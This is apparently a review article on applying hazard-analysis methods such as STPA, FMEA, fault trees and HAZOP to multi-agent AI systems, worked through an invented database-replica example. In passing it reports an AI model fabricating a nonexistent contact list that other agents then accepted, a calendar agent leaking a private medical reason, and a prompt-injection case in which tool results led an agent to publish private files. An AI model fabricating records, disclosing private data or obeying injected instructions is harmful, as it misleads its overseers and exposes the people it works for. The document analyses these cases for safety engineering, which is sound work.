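# Hazard analysis for multi-agent AI systems: finding unsafe interactions between controllers and shared resources

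## Hazard analysis and AI agents as controllers

Hazard analysis is a structured search of a system's design for ways the system could reach a dangerous state. Engineers do it before the system operates, working from diagrams, specifications and descriptions of intended behaviour. Aviation, nuclear power and chemical processing have relied on such methods for decades. More recently, researchers have begun to apply them to AI agents, which are systems that use tools to choose and carry out actions over several steps. Today these systems usually have a large language model at their core. Hazard analysis is well suited to groups of agents because several agents acting on the same database, budget or codebase can cause harm together even when each one follows its own rules and has passed its own tests.

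A hazard analysis can start while the design is still a sketch, because it uses a model of the system to work out what could happen. A test has to run the system, or part of it, and records what happened on that occasion. Leveson and Thomas (2018), whose *STPA Handbook* sets out System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method at the centre of the later sections, advise starting the analysis before engineers have settled the main design decisions. They also count test cases among its useful products. Tests can expose behaviour that nobody thought to include in the model.

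Risk scoring rates dangers that someone has already identified. The rating usually depends on how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, and Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) adopt this scheme for AI agents in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*. For agents, the likelihoods are hard to estimate. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) considered quantitative modelling of the danger that a developer loses control of the coding agents it uses internally, but set it aside. There is no established way to break such an event into steps with probabilities, there are no catastrophic precedents to count, and tests of what models are inclined to do are too immature to provide estimates. A hazard analysis can be done without these probabilities. Leveson and Thomas describe STPA as a worst-case method, for which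 it is enough that a path to the hazard exists. Some older methods, such as fault trees, do attach probabilities, so hazard analysis and risk scoring overlap.

CAST (Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory), the counterpart of STPA for investigating accidents, rests on the same account of how accidents happen. An investigator works backwards from a single known event, whereas the analyst of a new design must search many possible paths and cannot be sure of finding them all. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, know of no technique that could guarantee this. Carlucci and colleagues add that different analysts working from the same documents would plausibly draw different diagrams and arrive at different hazards. They regard this as normal for qualitative methods, which at least record the judgements so that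 others can check them. An analysis with no findings is therefore weak evidence that a design is safe.

### Losses and hazards

A loss is an outcome that stakeholders will not accept, such as injury, destroyed data or a leak of private information. Analysts usually identify losses by asking what each stakeholder values and what outcomes would violate those values. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong et al., 2026) does this for a calendar agent that resolves scheduling conflicts. The agent's user values privacy, so a leak of private information is a loss. Other people at a meeting value timely communication, so late notice of a change is also a loss.

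A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under some worst-case conditions. Distinguishing hazards from losses separates what designers can control from what they cannot. In Leveson and Thomas's example of a nuclear power plant, the hazard is a release of radioactive material and the loss is the deaths that follow. Whether anyone dies depends partly on the wind and on how close the nearest city is. Engineers cannot control the wind, but they can keep the material contained.

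A hazard must also be a state that the system never needs to be in. An aircraft in flight may crash, but flight is not a hazard because aircraft need to fly. The hazard must also describe the whole system, without naming a part or a cause. "Brake failure" is one possible cause of a hazard such as "aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground", so it is not itself a hazard. An analyst who writes one cause into the hazard is likely to overlook the others.

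### Controllers, controlled processes and shared resources

A controller is anything that issues commands to change the state of something else, called the controlled process. It can be an agent, a conventional program or a person. Feedback is the information that comes back about the controlled process, and it updates the controller's process model. The process model is the controller's representation of the controlled process's state, which in a simple program may be one stored number. A control algorithm then uses the process model and other inputs to select the next command. Engineers draw all these loops in one diagram, the control structure, with commands pointing down and feedback pointing up.

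An accident can start when a controller's process model doesn't match reality. Leveson and Thomas describe the landing of a Tupolev aircraft in Moscow in 2012. The aircraft touched down softly in a crosswind, and the switches that detect weight on the wheels did not activate. The automation's process model therefore still had the aircraft in the air, where thrust reversers are dangerous, so the automation kept them shut. The pilots expected the reversers to deploy as usual and quickly applied high engine power to stop sooner. Instead, the aircraft accelerated until it hit a highway embankment.

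The same component can be a controller in one loop and a controlled process in another. Aircraft automation, for example, commands the brakes and takes commands from the crew, and Barrett and colleagues point out that an AI system can likewise have both roles. An arrow in the diagram shows that a channel for a command exists, not that the command will be obeyed. The rest of the analysis examines what happens if the command never arrives or has no effect.

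A shared resource is a controlled process, or a supply it needs, that more than one controller can change or use up. Designers often have good reasons for sharing control. Leveson and Thomas, for example, mention operations that any of several operators can abort without going through a chain of command. With AI agents, the sharing may be less deliberate. When Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of companies in mid-2026, they found none that deliberately connected different agents across business functions through explicit protocols. Agents working for different people in one organisation could still interact through shared documents, calendars and codebases. These few consultations cannot show how common such links are, but they suggest that a diagram of messages between agents would miss some important ones.

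### A language model in the controller's role

Reid and colleagues describe an agent as a loop in which the model plans a step, acts through a tool, observes the outcome and repeats. The software around the model, known as the harness, turns the model's output into actions and the results into new input. This is close to an engineer's control loop, and a formal definition makes the comparison easier to check. *Soteria* (2026), a paper on formally verified planning, defines an agent as a tuple (M, T, E, Φ), in which M is the language model, T the set of tools, E the state of the environment, and Φ a set of logical formulas that every safe run must satisfy. Given a task in ordinary language, the agent produces a trace of triples (a, x, r), in which a is a tool call, x its arguments and r the returned result. Each call may change the environment's state from E to E′.

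In control terms, the model and its harness are the controller, a tool call with its arguments is a command, the part of E that the call changes is the controlled process, and r is feedback. The tuple has no separate entry for a process model. The nearest counterpart is the text in the model's context, including instructions and earlier results, together with whatever the model infers from that text. Engineers cannot read this counterpart directly, as they could a stored number. It can also go out of date, because other controllers using a shared resource change E between tool calls.

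An AI agent fits the role of a controller well enough to start an analysis, but a conventional brake controller follows a written control algorithm, while a language-model agent chooses commands based on instructions in ordinary language. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of 38 studies, warns that a plan can read fluently and still violate a safety requirement. Translating the instructions into formal rules that software can check also introduces errors. Doshi and colleagues describe a calendar agent that can list events, update them and send email. A user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease, and it clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting and discloses the reason to colleagues in the notification. The example is hypothetical, but the failure requires no attacker or forbidden tool.

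Behaviour also varies between runs. Reid and colleagues stress that an agent that can do a task may not do it consistently, and that small changes in a prompt's wording can alter the result. Some of the variation comes from the software around the model. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to AI tools that assist with hazard analysis, and lists the language model as one controller alongside the checking software, the export gate and the on-call engineer. The hazards it reports include governing rules that change from one run to the next and outputs silently attributed to different versions of the model. A written rule such as "remove a machine only when three are running" therefore states what the agent ought to do, but does not guarantee that it always will.

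An agent can gain new tools while in service, unlike a brake controller, whose outputs are fixed at the factory. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside tools, makes this easy, and Doshi and colleagues observe that the added tools can interact in ways that are hard to anticipate. A control structure drawn at design time may therefore lack commands that the agent can now issue. Tool results also enter the same text as the instructions, so what the diagram shows as feedback can act as a command. In a GitHub case that Doshi and colleagues cite, injected instructions led an agent to read private files and publish their contents in a public repository. They propose keeping agents narrow and using controls outside the agent to limit its tool calls, which would also give the analyst a more stable list of commands to examine.

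Hazard analysts have some practice with controllers like AI agents, since they have long included people in their diagrams, and people also interpret loose instructions and vary from day to day. Barrett and colleagues use this similarity to argue that STPA suits AI systems, while conceding that speed and the scale of possible deception may set AI apart. Their framework covers one simple control loop and leaves multi-agent systems to later work. Reid and colleagues add that many agents may run from a single specification, so a flaw in it appears in all of them at once, which would not happen in a workforce of people who think independently.

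### Broken parts and unsafe interactions

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) distinguishes accidents caused by a component failing from accidents caused by interactions between components that may all have worked correctly. A tank that corrodes and bursts under pressure is an example of component failure, and stronger metal or a relief valve would help. The loss of the Mars Polar Lander was an interaction accident. When the spacecraft deployed its landing legs, their sensors produced brief false signals, which was normal and expected. The software engineers had been told that such signals meant the craft had landed, so the software shut down the descent engines about 40 metres above the surface. The legs and the software both met their requirements. Making either more reliable would not have prevented the crash, because the design did not account for their interaction.

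The distinction depends on having requirements to compare behaviour with. Leveson notes that where nobody has specified or assumed any requirements, nothing a component does can count as a failure. This is a practical difficulty with language-model agents. If the calendar agent's instructions said only to resolve clashes and notify everyone affected, it is hard to say whether the agent failed or its instructions were inadequate. The hazard is that a message gives private information to people who should not have it. This hazard is the same in either case, which is a reason to start from it and classify its causes later.

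### The replica example

The following sections try each method on one small system. A company keeps its database in three replicas, which are full copies on separate machines that answer users' requests. At least two replicas must be serving at all times. Three agents act on this pool of replicas, which is their shared resource:

| Agent | Command | When the agent may give it | Feedback it uses |
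|---|---|---|---|
| Cost agent | Take one replica out of service, to save money | If it sees three serving | Number of replicas serving |
| Maintenance agent | Take one replica out of service, to work on it | If it sees three serving | Number of replicas serving |
| Scaling agent | Restore replicas to service | When load rises | Load on the database |

Write *n* for the number of replicas that are serving, so that *n* can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. In the notation of Leveson and Thomas, which links each hazard to the losses it can lead to, the analysis starts from two lines:

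- **L-1:** Users lose access to the data.
- **H-1:** The database has fewer than two replicas serving (*n* < 2). [L-1]

H-1 can occur without L-1. On a quiet night, one replica may answer every request without any user noticing. The worst-case conditions are a surge in load that one machine cannot handle, or a crash of that machine before another is back in service. H-1 does not mention agents because *n* can fall below two through hardware failure as well as through removal by an agent.

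## How agents that each follow their rules can cause harm together

In the replica example, the cost agent and the maintenance agent follow the same rule: take one replica out of service only if three are serving. Either agent acting alone would leave two replicas in service. Suppose, however, that both check the pool at nearly the same moment:

| Time | Event | Replicas serving (*n*) |
|---|---|---|
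| 10:00:00 | The cost agent reads the count and gets three | 3 |
| 10:00:05 | The maintenance agent reads the count and gets three | 3 |
| 10:00:20 | The cost agent takes replica A out of service | 2 |
| 10:00:25 | The maintenance agent takes replica B out of service | 1 |

One replica is left, so the system has reached hazard H-1 (fewer than two replicas serving). Neither agent broke its rule, because the rule depends on the replica count the agent reads, and both agents read a count of three.

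The pool falls to one whenever each agent reads the count before the other has acted. If the maintenance agent had read the count at 10:00:21, it would have found two replicas and left them alone. The danger comes from the delay between reading and acting, which tends to be longer for a language-model agent than for a short script because the model generates its reasoning and its tool call in between. If the pool starts every hour with three replicas, and each agent checks it once an hour at a random moment and acts 20 seconds later, the two agents would collide in about 1.1% of hours, or roughly once every four days. A test of a few hours would probably miss this. Reading the count again just before acting would shorten the delay but not remove it.

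The cost agent and the scaling agent conflict in a different way. Say the database receives 180 requests per second, and the scaling agent restores a replica when any machine handles more than 80. With three replicas serving, each handles 60, and the cost agent removes one. The remaining two now handle 90 each, so the scaling agent restores the third. The cost agent then removes one again, and the cycle continues for as long as traffic stays at this level. H-1 does not occur in this loop, since *n* only alternates between two and three. The loop still wastes work, because each returning replica has to catch up on the data it missed. It also makes H-1 more likely, since every return to three lets both the cost agent and the maintenance agent remove a replica again.

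*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) and *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) both argue that safe agents can form an unsafe group. The replica example shows that this can happen. An analyst also needs to know which mechanisms to look for and how readily they arise among language-model agents.

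### Opposing commands and stale readings

Two controllers issue opposing commands when they push one process towards different states. In the loop above, the cost and scaling agents alternate such commands. Commands can also conflict on a single machine. Suppose the maintenance agent takes replica A out of service to repair its disk. Load then rises, and the scaling agent follows its rule and restores A during the repair. This adds a serving replica, but A may return wrong data or crash. The scaling agent receives feedback only about load, so it cannot determine why A was out of service.

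In a stale reading, a controller acts on information that was correct when it arrived but no longer is. The double removal is a conflict of this kind. Another can occur in programming, where commercial coding tools already start several worker agents in parallel on parts of one task (Reid et al., 2026). One worker might rename a function throughout a codebase while another, using an earlier copy, adds a call to the old name. Each change passes its own tests, and the edits may not touch the same lines, but the combined program fails when it reaches the new call.

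### Deadlock

In a deadlock, each controller holds something another needs, and all of them wait. Suppose that copying data between two replicas requires exclusive access to both, and that a replica serves no users while an agent holds it. The cost agent may hold replica A and wait for B while the maintenance agent holds B and waits for A. Neither has issued a harmful command, but only one replica is serving users until an agent releases the replica it holds.

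Computer scientists have studied this problem since the 1960s through a puzzle called the Dining Philosophers. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs both adjacent forks to eat. If they all pick up their left fork first, each holds one fork and nobody can eat. In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) had language-model agents play the philosophers. On each turn, an agent could grab the left fork, grab the right fork, release what it held, or wait. It could see only its own two forks and its own record of hunger and meals. An episode counted as a deadlock if every agent held exactly one fork, or if the 30-turn limit was reached before all of them had eaten enough.

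The following rates come from runs in which the agents could not communicate and had only a neutral statement of the goal:

| Agent | Deadlock when all act at once | Deadlock when agents act in turn | Episodes per setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 0% | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 60.0% | 20 |
| Grok 4.1 | 70.0% | 25.0% | 20 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 76.7% | 0% | 30 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.0% | 0% | 30 |
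| Random moves | 13.3% | 0% | 30 |

No model did better than random moves when all agents acted at once. Identical agents in identical positions tend to make the same choice, and random moves break that pattern. However, the samples are small, and GPT-5.2's deadlock rate is statistically indistinguishable from that of random moves. The measure is also strict, since an episode counts as a deadlock as soon as the standoff appears, even though an agent could still release its fork. Acting in turn solved the problem for most models because each agent could see the result of the previous move. Claude Opus 4.5 still deadlocked in some turn-based episodes because time ran out, with waits making up about 36% of its actions in those episodes.

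Hasan and BusiReddyGari then varied the setup for one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. When they added a paragraph to the prompt telling agents in even-numbered seats to take the right fork first and those in odd-numbered seats to take the left, deadlock fell from 90% to zero in 20 episodes. Prompting agents to reason about what the others would do cut it to 5%. Three rounds of messages before each move also brought it to zero but required four to five times as many model calls, while a single round left it at 86.7%. With ten philosophers instead of five, the rate was 10%. Zero deadlocks in 20 episodes is still compatible with a true rate of up to 16%. The experimenters also varied group size for Llama 4 Maverick, but these results don't show whether the other remedies work on models besides Gemini.

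Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines the outcome. Their results support the importance of the protocol, since the same model went from no deadlocks to deadlock in every episode when the prompt changed. The results fit the claim about capability less well, because GPT-5.2 deadlocked clearly less often than Gemini, Llama or Grok under the same protocol. The protocol result is more useful for hazard analysis, because an analyst can tell from a design, before anyone runs it, whether agents act simultaneously, whether they acquire resources in an agreed order and how many times they confer before acting.

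### Exhaustion of a common supply

Several controllers can exhaust a shared resource even when each uses a modest amount. Suppose a cloud provider accepts up to 100 commands a minute from the company, and each of the three agents sends up to 40. Together they can send 120. If the provider then rejects the scaling agent's command to restore a replica, H-1 may last longer.

Most experiments on this problem with language models use a simulation called GovSim, which Piatti and colleagues introduced in 2024 with a fishery, a pasture and a supply of clean water. In the fishery, as *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes it, agents decide simultaneously how much to catch each month and then discuss freely. A run lasts up to 12 months and ends early if the fish run out. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*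 (2026) gives the rule for the stock in a version with five agents:

*S*ₜ₊₁ = min(*C*ₜ₊₁, 2 × max[0, *S*ₜ − *H*ₜ])

Here *S*ₜ is the stock before round *t*, *H*ₜ is the total catch in that round, and *C*ₜ₊₁ is the most the lake can hold in the next round. The remaining fish double in number, up to that maximum. A full lake of 100 tons can therefore lose 50 tons a month indefinitely, which is 10 tons for each of the five agents. If each takes 12, the first month leaves 40 tons, which grow to 80. The second month leaves 20, which grow to 40. In the third month the agents try to catch 60 tons, but only 40 are left, so they empty the lake. Each agent exceeded the sustainable catch by only two tons a month, which might look harmless in any single agent's record.

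*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) recounts that most groups of agents in the original experiments failed to preserve the resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) tested six newer models on a shared pool of money that also doubled each round, up to $120, and collapsed if it fell below $12. When all agents had equal power, five of the six models sustained the pool for the full 12 rounds, and OpenAI's o4-mini exhausted it. That model was also the least accurate at working out how much an agent could sustainably take. This is weak evidence at best of a link between accuracy and the pool's survival, since the correlation of 0.74 comes from only six models (*p* = 0.09).

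The result changed when one agent dominated the group. The pool's survival then depended closely on how much that agent took (a correlation of −0.93, *p* = 0.008), and accurate reasoning by the others could not save it. A designer who relies on capable models to restrain themselves would therefore also have to check whether any single agent can exhaust the pool.

Agents may coordinate better when each is prompted to work out whether its role overlaps with the others' and whether they are competing for the same thing, as in *Theory of Scene* (2026). In the fishery run the paper prints, all five agents choose to catch 10 tons in the first month without anyone proposing that figure. This single example doesn't show how often the approach works. However, *Draining the Energy Commons* cites experiments in which stronger reasoning did not reliably produce cooperation, and capable models failed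 to coordinate even when they gave up nothing by doing so.

In some shortages, agents cannot all meet their needs without taking more than the shared resource can support. In one setting of *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, the lake's capacity can fall to 56, which supports a catch of 28 per round, but five agents need 7 each, or 35 in total. Unless savings from outside the lake make up the difference, the group has to reduce its needs or lose members. An analyst could find this conflict by adding up the agents' needs.

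### Gaps and unclear authority

Harm can also occur when no agent issues a command that is needed. After the double removal, only one replica is serving, and an agent needs to restore another. The cost and maintenance agents have no rule for doing so. The scaling agent can restore replicas, but it responds to load, and load on a quiet night may be too low to trigger it. The database then stays in a hazardous state until traffic picks up in the morning, when the risk of overload is greatest. This can happen even though every agent carries out its own task, because none is responsible for keeping at least two replicas in service.

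Reid and colleagues describe an invented travel booking with a similar gap. A contractor asks the company's chatbot for a trip to a conference in Sydney, and the chatbot passes a booking agent an accurate summary that leaves out the departure airport and class of travel. The booking agent assumes the usual case, an executive leaving from head office, and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong city. Reid and colleagues propose a form with required fields, so that an empty field stops the booking and sends the question back. The form works because it makes one agent responsible for the missing information, but it would not help with a task the designers did not anticipate.

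Authority can become unclear when control passes from one controller to another. Suppose an engineer takes over the replica pool from the scaling agent during an outage. If the engineer thinks the agent is off when it is still running, both will issue commands, and if the agent stops before the engineer is ready, neither will. A diagram of who is in charge before and after the handover would look correct in either case, so the analyst also has to examine the handover itself.

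Agents that start other agents create more of these intervals. Reid and colleagues describe a case in which someone shuts down a supervising agent but its sub-agents keep working without direction. They suggest passing the shutdown automatically to every sub-agent and giving each one a time limit in case the signal fails. Delegation can also make it unclear who approved a command. An agent without permission to delete a record may ask one that has it, and the second agent may treat the request as already authorised. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, which long predates language models. Reid and colleagues consider language-model agents especially prone to it because developers generally do not train models to question the authority behind an instruction.

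### Indirect coupling

Two controllers can affect each other without exchanging messages or commanding the same machine, if one changes a quantity that the other relies on. Suppose the company adds a reporting agent that runs large queries on the database every night. The queries slow the replicas. The scaling agent detects a rise in load and restores a replica that the maintenance agent is still repairing. The reporting agent doesn't control the pool, so an analyst whose diagram included only the three agents that do would leave out the cause.

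Markets provide well-known examples because traders both change prices and react to them. Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026), in *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, cite the pricing algorithms of German fuel sellers, which began to react to one another and raised prices without any explicit agreement. They also cite the "Flash Crash" of 2010, when automated trading systems reacted to each other and the market lost nearly a trillion dollars within minutes. Their concern is legal, because draft European guidelines on incident reporting assumed that a single system would be to blame. Neither case involved language-model agents, but the same mechanism applies to them because it needs only a shared quantity and controllers that respond to it. The harm may not develop as fast as it did in the Flash Crash, since language-model agents usually take longer over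 each decision than a trading program.

### An invented contact list in the AI Village

Agents can also mislead each other through a shared record. In the AI Village, a public experiment run by AI Digest, agents from several companies pursue a common goal. Each has its own computer and memory, and they share a group chat. In May and June 2025, four agents were organising an event for 100 people: OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.

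According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, o3 referred to a mailing list of 93 people that did not exist and told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one, named as an export of the 93 contacts. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the list, although several people told them it had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its own mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the other agents and the help desk. The agents ran for about two hours a day, so the search took each of them about eight hours. No greater harm resulted, and the event took place.

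Reid and colleagues blame the shared file system. They say that every agent that came across the file took it as proof that the list was real, and that the agents' memories then made the belief harder to correct. AI Digest puts more weight on memory, saying that the other agents tended to accept what o3 told them and record it in their memories as fact. *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, by AI Digest, reproduces a message from the operator that supports the second account. The message was about another false belief, that sign-ups for the event had gone missing, and told the agents that one of them had probably made this up before they all recorded it. The group chat was a third channel. The file may well have made the list more convincing, but the published accounts do not separate its effect from that of chat and memory.

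The case began with a fabrication by o3, so it is better evidence of how an interaction can enlarge one agent's error than of how agents that each follow their rules can cause harm. Feedback from the shared record seemed to confirm the false entry in each agent's process model. Using models from three companies did not prevent this, although differences between models are sometimes proposed as a safeguard. Reid and colleagues recommend that shared files record who created them and on what evidence. With that information, the agents could have distinguished Sonnet's empty file from one that someone had found.

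### How often agents fail to coordinate

The most widely cited figure on how often such problems occur comes from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which classified failures in records of multi-agent systems attempting tasks. Six human experts developed a list of failure types from 150 of these records. OpenAI's o1 model then used the list to label 1,642 records from seven software frameworks for building teams of agents. Its labels agreed with human labels at a Cohen's kappa of 0.77, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

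About 32% of the labels fell under failures between agents. This figure is the source of the claim, repeated by Reid and colleagues, that roughly one in three multi-agent failures is due to miscoordination. However, it is a share of labels, not of failed runs, and one run can have several labels. The category is also broad and includes agents that drift from the task, withhold information or fail to ask for clarification. Its largest part, at 13.2 percentage points, is mismatches between an agent's reasoning and its action, which could happen to an agent working alone. Without these, the share falls to about 19%.

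The records come from selected frameworks and tasks, so they are not a sample of systems in commercial use. The underlying models were from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7. Most of the failures involve teams whose agents miscommunicated while working on a common task. The agents in the replica example have separate tasks and never communicate, so the one-third figure can't be used to estimate how often conflicts like theirs occur.

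## FMEA, fault trees, HAZOP and FRAM

*Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014), a review for the nuclear industry, covers the three most widely used hazard analysis methods: failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), fault tree analysis, and the hazard and operability study (HAZOP). All three are decades old and predate most safety-critical software. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is newer and comes from research on how people and organisations work.

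The double removal in the replica example is useful for comparing these methods because it happens without anything breaking. Because the conflict is already known, the example can show where it would appear in each method's results, but not whether an analyst would have found it unaided.

### Failure modes and effects analysis

An FMEA starts from a list of the system's parts and the purpose of each. For every part, the analyst writes down the ways it can fail (failure modes), with their causes and effects. *Guideline for Failure Modes and Effects Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Lindsey, 2024), a handbook for NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, has analysts trace the effects on the part itself, the next larger unit and the whole system. The result is a worksheet with one row for each failure mode.

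The analyst also scores each row for severity, occurrence (how likely the failure is) and detectability. A high detectability score means that the failure would probably go unnoticed. The product of the scores is the risk priority number (RPN), which teams use to decide what to work on first:

RPN = severity × occurrence × detectability

Lindsey scores each factor from 1 to 5, so the highest possible RPN is 125. Her detectability score also covers whether anything would prevent the failure or reduce its effects. According to *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, health-care teams usually use 10-point scales, which raise the maximum to 1,000.

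Part of a worksheet for the replica database might look like this, with scores invented for illustration:

| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replica | Crashes | *n* falls from 3 to 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| Replica counter | Reports three when two are serving | An agent may remove another, leaving *n* = 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 16 |
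| Cost agent | Removes a replica after seeing only two | *n* = 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 24 |
| Scaling agent | Ignores a rise in load | Slow answers to users | 3 | 2 | 2 | 12 |

The FMEA has no row for the double removal, since both agents followed their rule. Listing both removals as failures would not help, because Lindsey's first ground rule is that only one failure mode exists at a time, and each removal on its own leaves two replicas serving, which is acceptable. For analyses of single tasks, Lindsey counts mistimed actions as failures, so a careful analyst might add a row for a removal that comes too long after the reading. But the agents' rule sets no time limit, so the analyst would have no basis for calling 20 seconds too long.

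*Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002) describes the double failure matrix, an extension that does consider pairs of failures. The matrix lists every failure along both its rows and its columns, and each cell gives the effect of one pair. In the handbook's example, fuel reaches a motor through two parallel branches. A valve stuck closed in one branch is tolerable, but a valve stuck closed in each branch stops the flow. An analyst could list commands instead of failures, and the cell for a removal by the cost agent and a removal by the maintenance agent would then contain *n* = 1. The matrix soon becomes unwieldy, since ten commands make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Stamatelatos and colleagues consider it feasible only for systems with few redundant components.

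Lindsey also describes an FMEA for interfaces. Its failure modes are exchanges between parts that go missing, degrade or become excessive, including exchanges that nobody planned. This is important for the replica example because the cost and maintenance agents have no designed link and affect each other only through the pool. If the analyst treats the replica count as an interface between them, the worksheet gains a row:

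| Interface | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detectability | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replica count, which both agents read | Goes out of date between a reading and the removal that follows | Both agents remove a replica, leaving *n* = 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 80 |

The new row has the highest RPN of the five. It also leads to a remedy that the single-agent rows do not, such as requiring an agent to reserve the pool before it reads the count, so that no other agent can remove a replica in the meantime.

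The RPN depends heavily on the period the analyst chooses. On Lindsey's scale, a probability above 0.1% and up to 2% scores 1 for occurrence, and anything above 50% scores 5. The chance of a collision is about 1.1% in any one hour, which scores 1, and about 23% over a day, which scores 3. Over a month a collision is almost certain, which scores 5. The same conflict therefore has an RPN of 16, 48 or 80. An example from Lindsey uses a whole mission of just over three years, and a long period also makes sense for a database that runs continuously. Multiplying the scores can also hide differences between failures. With equal detectability, a very rare catastrophic failure (severity 5 × occurrence 1) gets the same RPN as a trivial one that happens constantly (severity 1 × occurrence 5).

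Another difficulty is knowing how an agent can fail. Teikari notes that manufacturers' instructions and operating experience supply the failure modes of hardware, whereas those of software are generally unknown. Lists of agent failures could fill part of the gap. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues propose six for groups of agents within one organisation:

- unreliable results that spread from agent to agent;
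- messages that agents lose or misread;
- similar models that fail on the same input;
- agents that reinforce one another's errors;
- wrong assumptions about what other agents know or will do;
- individually sensible goals that produce a poor result for the group.

An analyst could check every pair of agents against this list and add a row wherever an item applies. The double removal would fall under wrong assumptions, because each agent acts as if nothing else will change the count. Reid and colleagues don't claim the list is exhaustive.

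Lindsey recommends FMEA because it identifies single points of failure, which are parts whose failure alone would defeat the mission, and checks whether backups work. Engineers can also use the worksheet during operation to trace a symptom to its cause. FMEA is useful in the same ways for the replica database, where a failed counter or an agent that ignores its rule would remain a danger even after someone had fixed the conflict. The scores are harder to apply to agents, because companies do not yet have failure records for them like those for valves and amplifiers.

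### Fault tree analysis

Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction, from an unwanted outcome back to its causes. The analyst needs a description of the system, a chosen boundary, and one unwanted event, called the top event. The analyst then identifies the immediate events necessary and sufficient to cause it, and repeats this for each of those events until further breakdown is no longer useful. An OR gate connects events when any one of them is enough to cause the event above, and an AND gate connects them when all must occur.

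Stamatelatos and colleagues advise analysts to "think small" at each step. If no water comes out of a tap, the immediate causes are that the tap is blocked or that no water is reaching it. A burst pipe outside the house may be the real cause, but it belongs further down the tree. Small steps make the analyst less likely to jump to a familiar explanation and overlook the others.

The main result of a fault tree analysis is a list of minimal cut sets, which are the smallest combinations of basic events that would produce the top event. Given a probability for each basic event, the analyst can also estimate the probability of the top event.

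In the replica example, the top event is H-1. A simplified tree has four branches under an OR gate:

- **H-1: fewer than two replicas serving.** Any one of these is enough:
  - One replica crashes AND a second replica crashes.
  - An agent takes one replica out of service AND another replica crashes.
  - An agent takes one replica out of service AND an agent breaks its rule by removing another.
  - The cost agent removes one replica AND the maintenance agent removes another AND each read the count before the other acted.

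In the second branch, even a correct removal leaves no spare, so a single crash then produces H-1. An ordinary FMEA could miss this because the removal is not a failure. A fault tree can include it because fault trees cover faults, a term Stamatelatos and colleagues use more broadly than "failure". In their example, a bridge attendant gives the command to open at the wrong moment and the bridge opens properly, which is a fault but not a failure of the bridge.

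An analyst could easily leave out the fourth branch, the double removal. Once one replica is out of service, the analyst has to explain how an agent could remove a second. The rule forbids removal when only two are serving, so the analyst may conclude that the agent broke its rule, which is the third branch, and stop there. To find the fourth, the analyst must also consider when the agent read the count. The tree looks just as complete without the fourth branch. Stamatelatos and colleagues state explicitly that a fault tree contains only the faults its analyst considers realistic.

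Calculating probabilities has a similar weakness. Analysts usually multiply the probabilities of the events in a cut set, which, as Teikari points out, assumes the events are independent. Two agents that check the pool at random moments nearly meet this assumption. But if the company schedules both checks for the start of every hour, the agents will collide almost every time, and multiplying will give a probability that is far too low. Stamatelatos and colleagues treat a cut set of identical components as a warning that one cause could disable them all. Analysts should treat two agents that share a schedule or a language model the same way.

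Fault trees also handle time poorly. The priority AND gate can require events to happen in a fixed order, but the double removal depends on two intervals overlapping, so the analyst has to write that condition in by hand. The loop between the cost and scaling agents is even harder to model, because a tree runs in one direction and analysts have to cut any feedback loop before they can draw it. The loop would also need its own top event, such as "replicas repeatedly leave and rejoin the pool", because H-1 does not occur in it.

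One argument for fault trees is that they can cross the boundaries between subsystems. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that this has helped engineers find interactions that defeat redundancy, and that often only 10% to 20% of the basic events contribute significantly to the top event's probability, so engineers can concentrate on a few causes. For the Minuteman missile, three trees gave a complete overview of a complex system. According to the handbook's foreword, serious accidents can also arise from several frequent and nearly harmless events, and these are often more of a threat than a single rare mishap. The double removal is an accident of this type. But the evidence comes from aerospace hardware, for which engineers can often obtain failure rates. For agents, the cut sets are likely to be more useful than the probabilities.

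### Hazard and operability study

The chemical industry developed HAZOP to examine plants in which materials flow through pipes and tanks. A team of specialists from different fields divides a diagram of the system into sections. For each section, the team combines guide words with parameters to describe possible deviations from normal operation. For example, "more" and "flow" give "increased flow". Teikari lists the common guide words as "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than". Where sequence matters, teams also use words such as "early" and "late".

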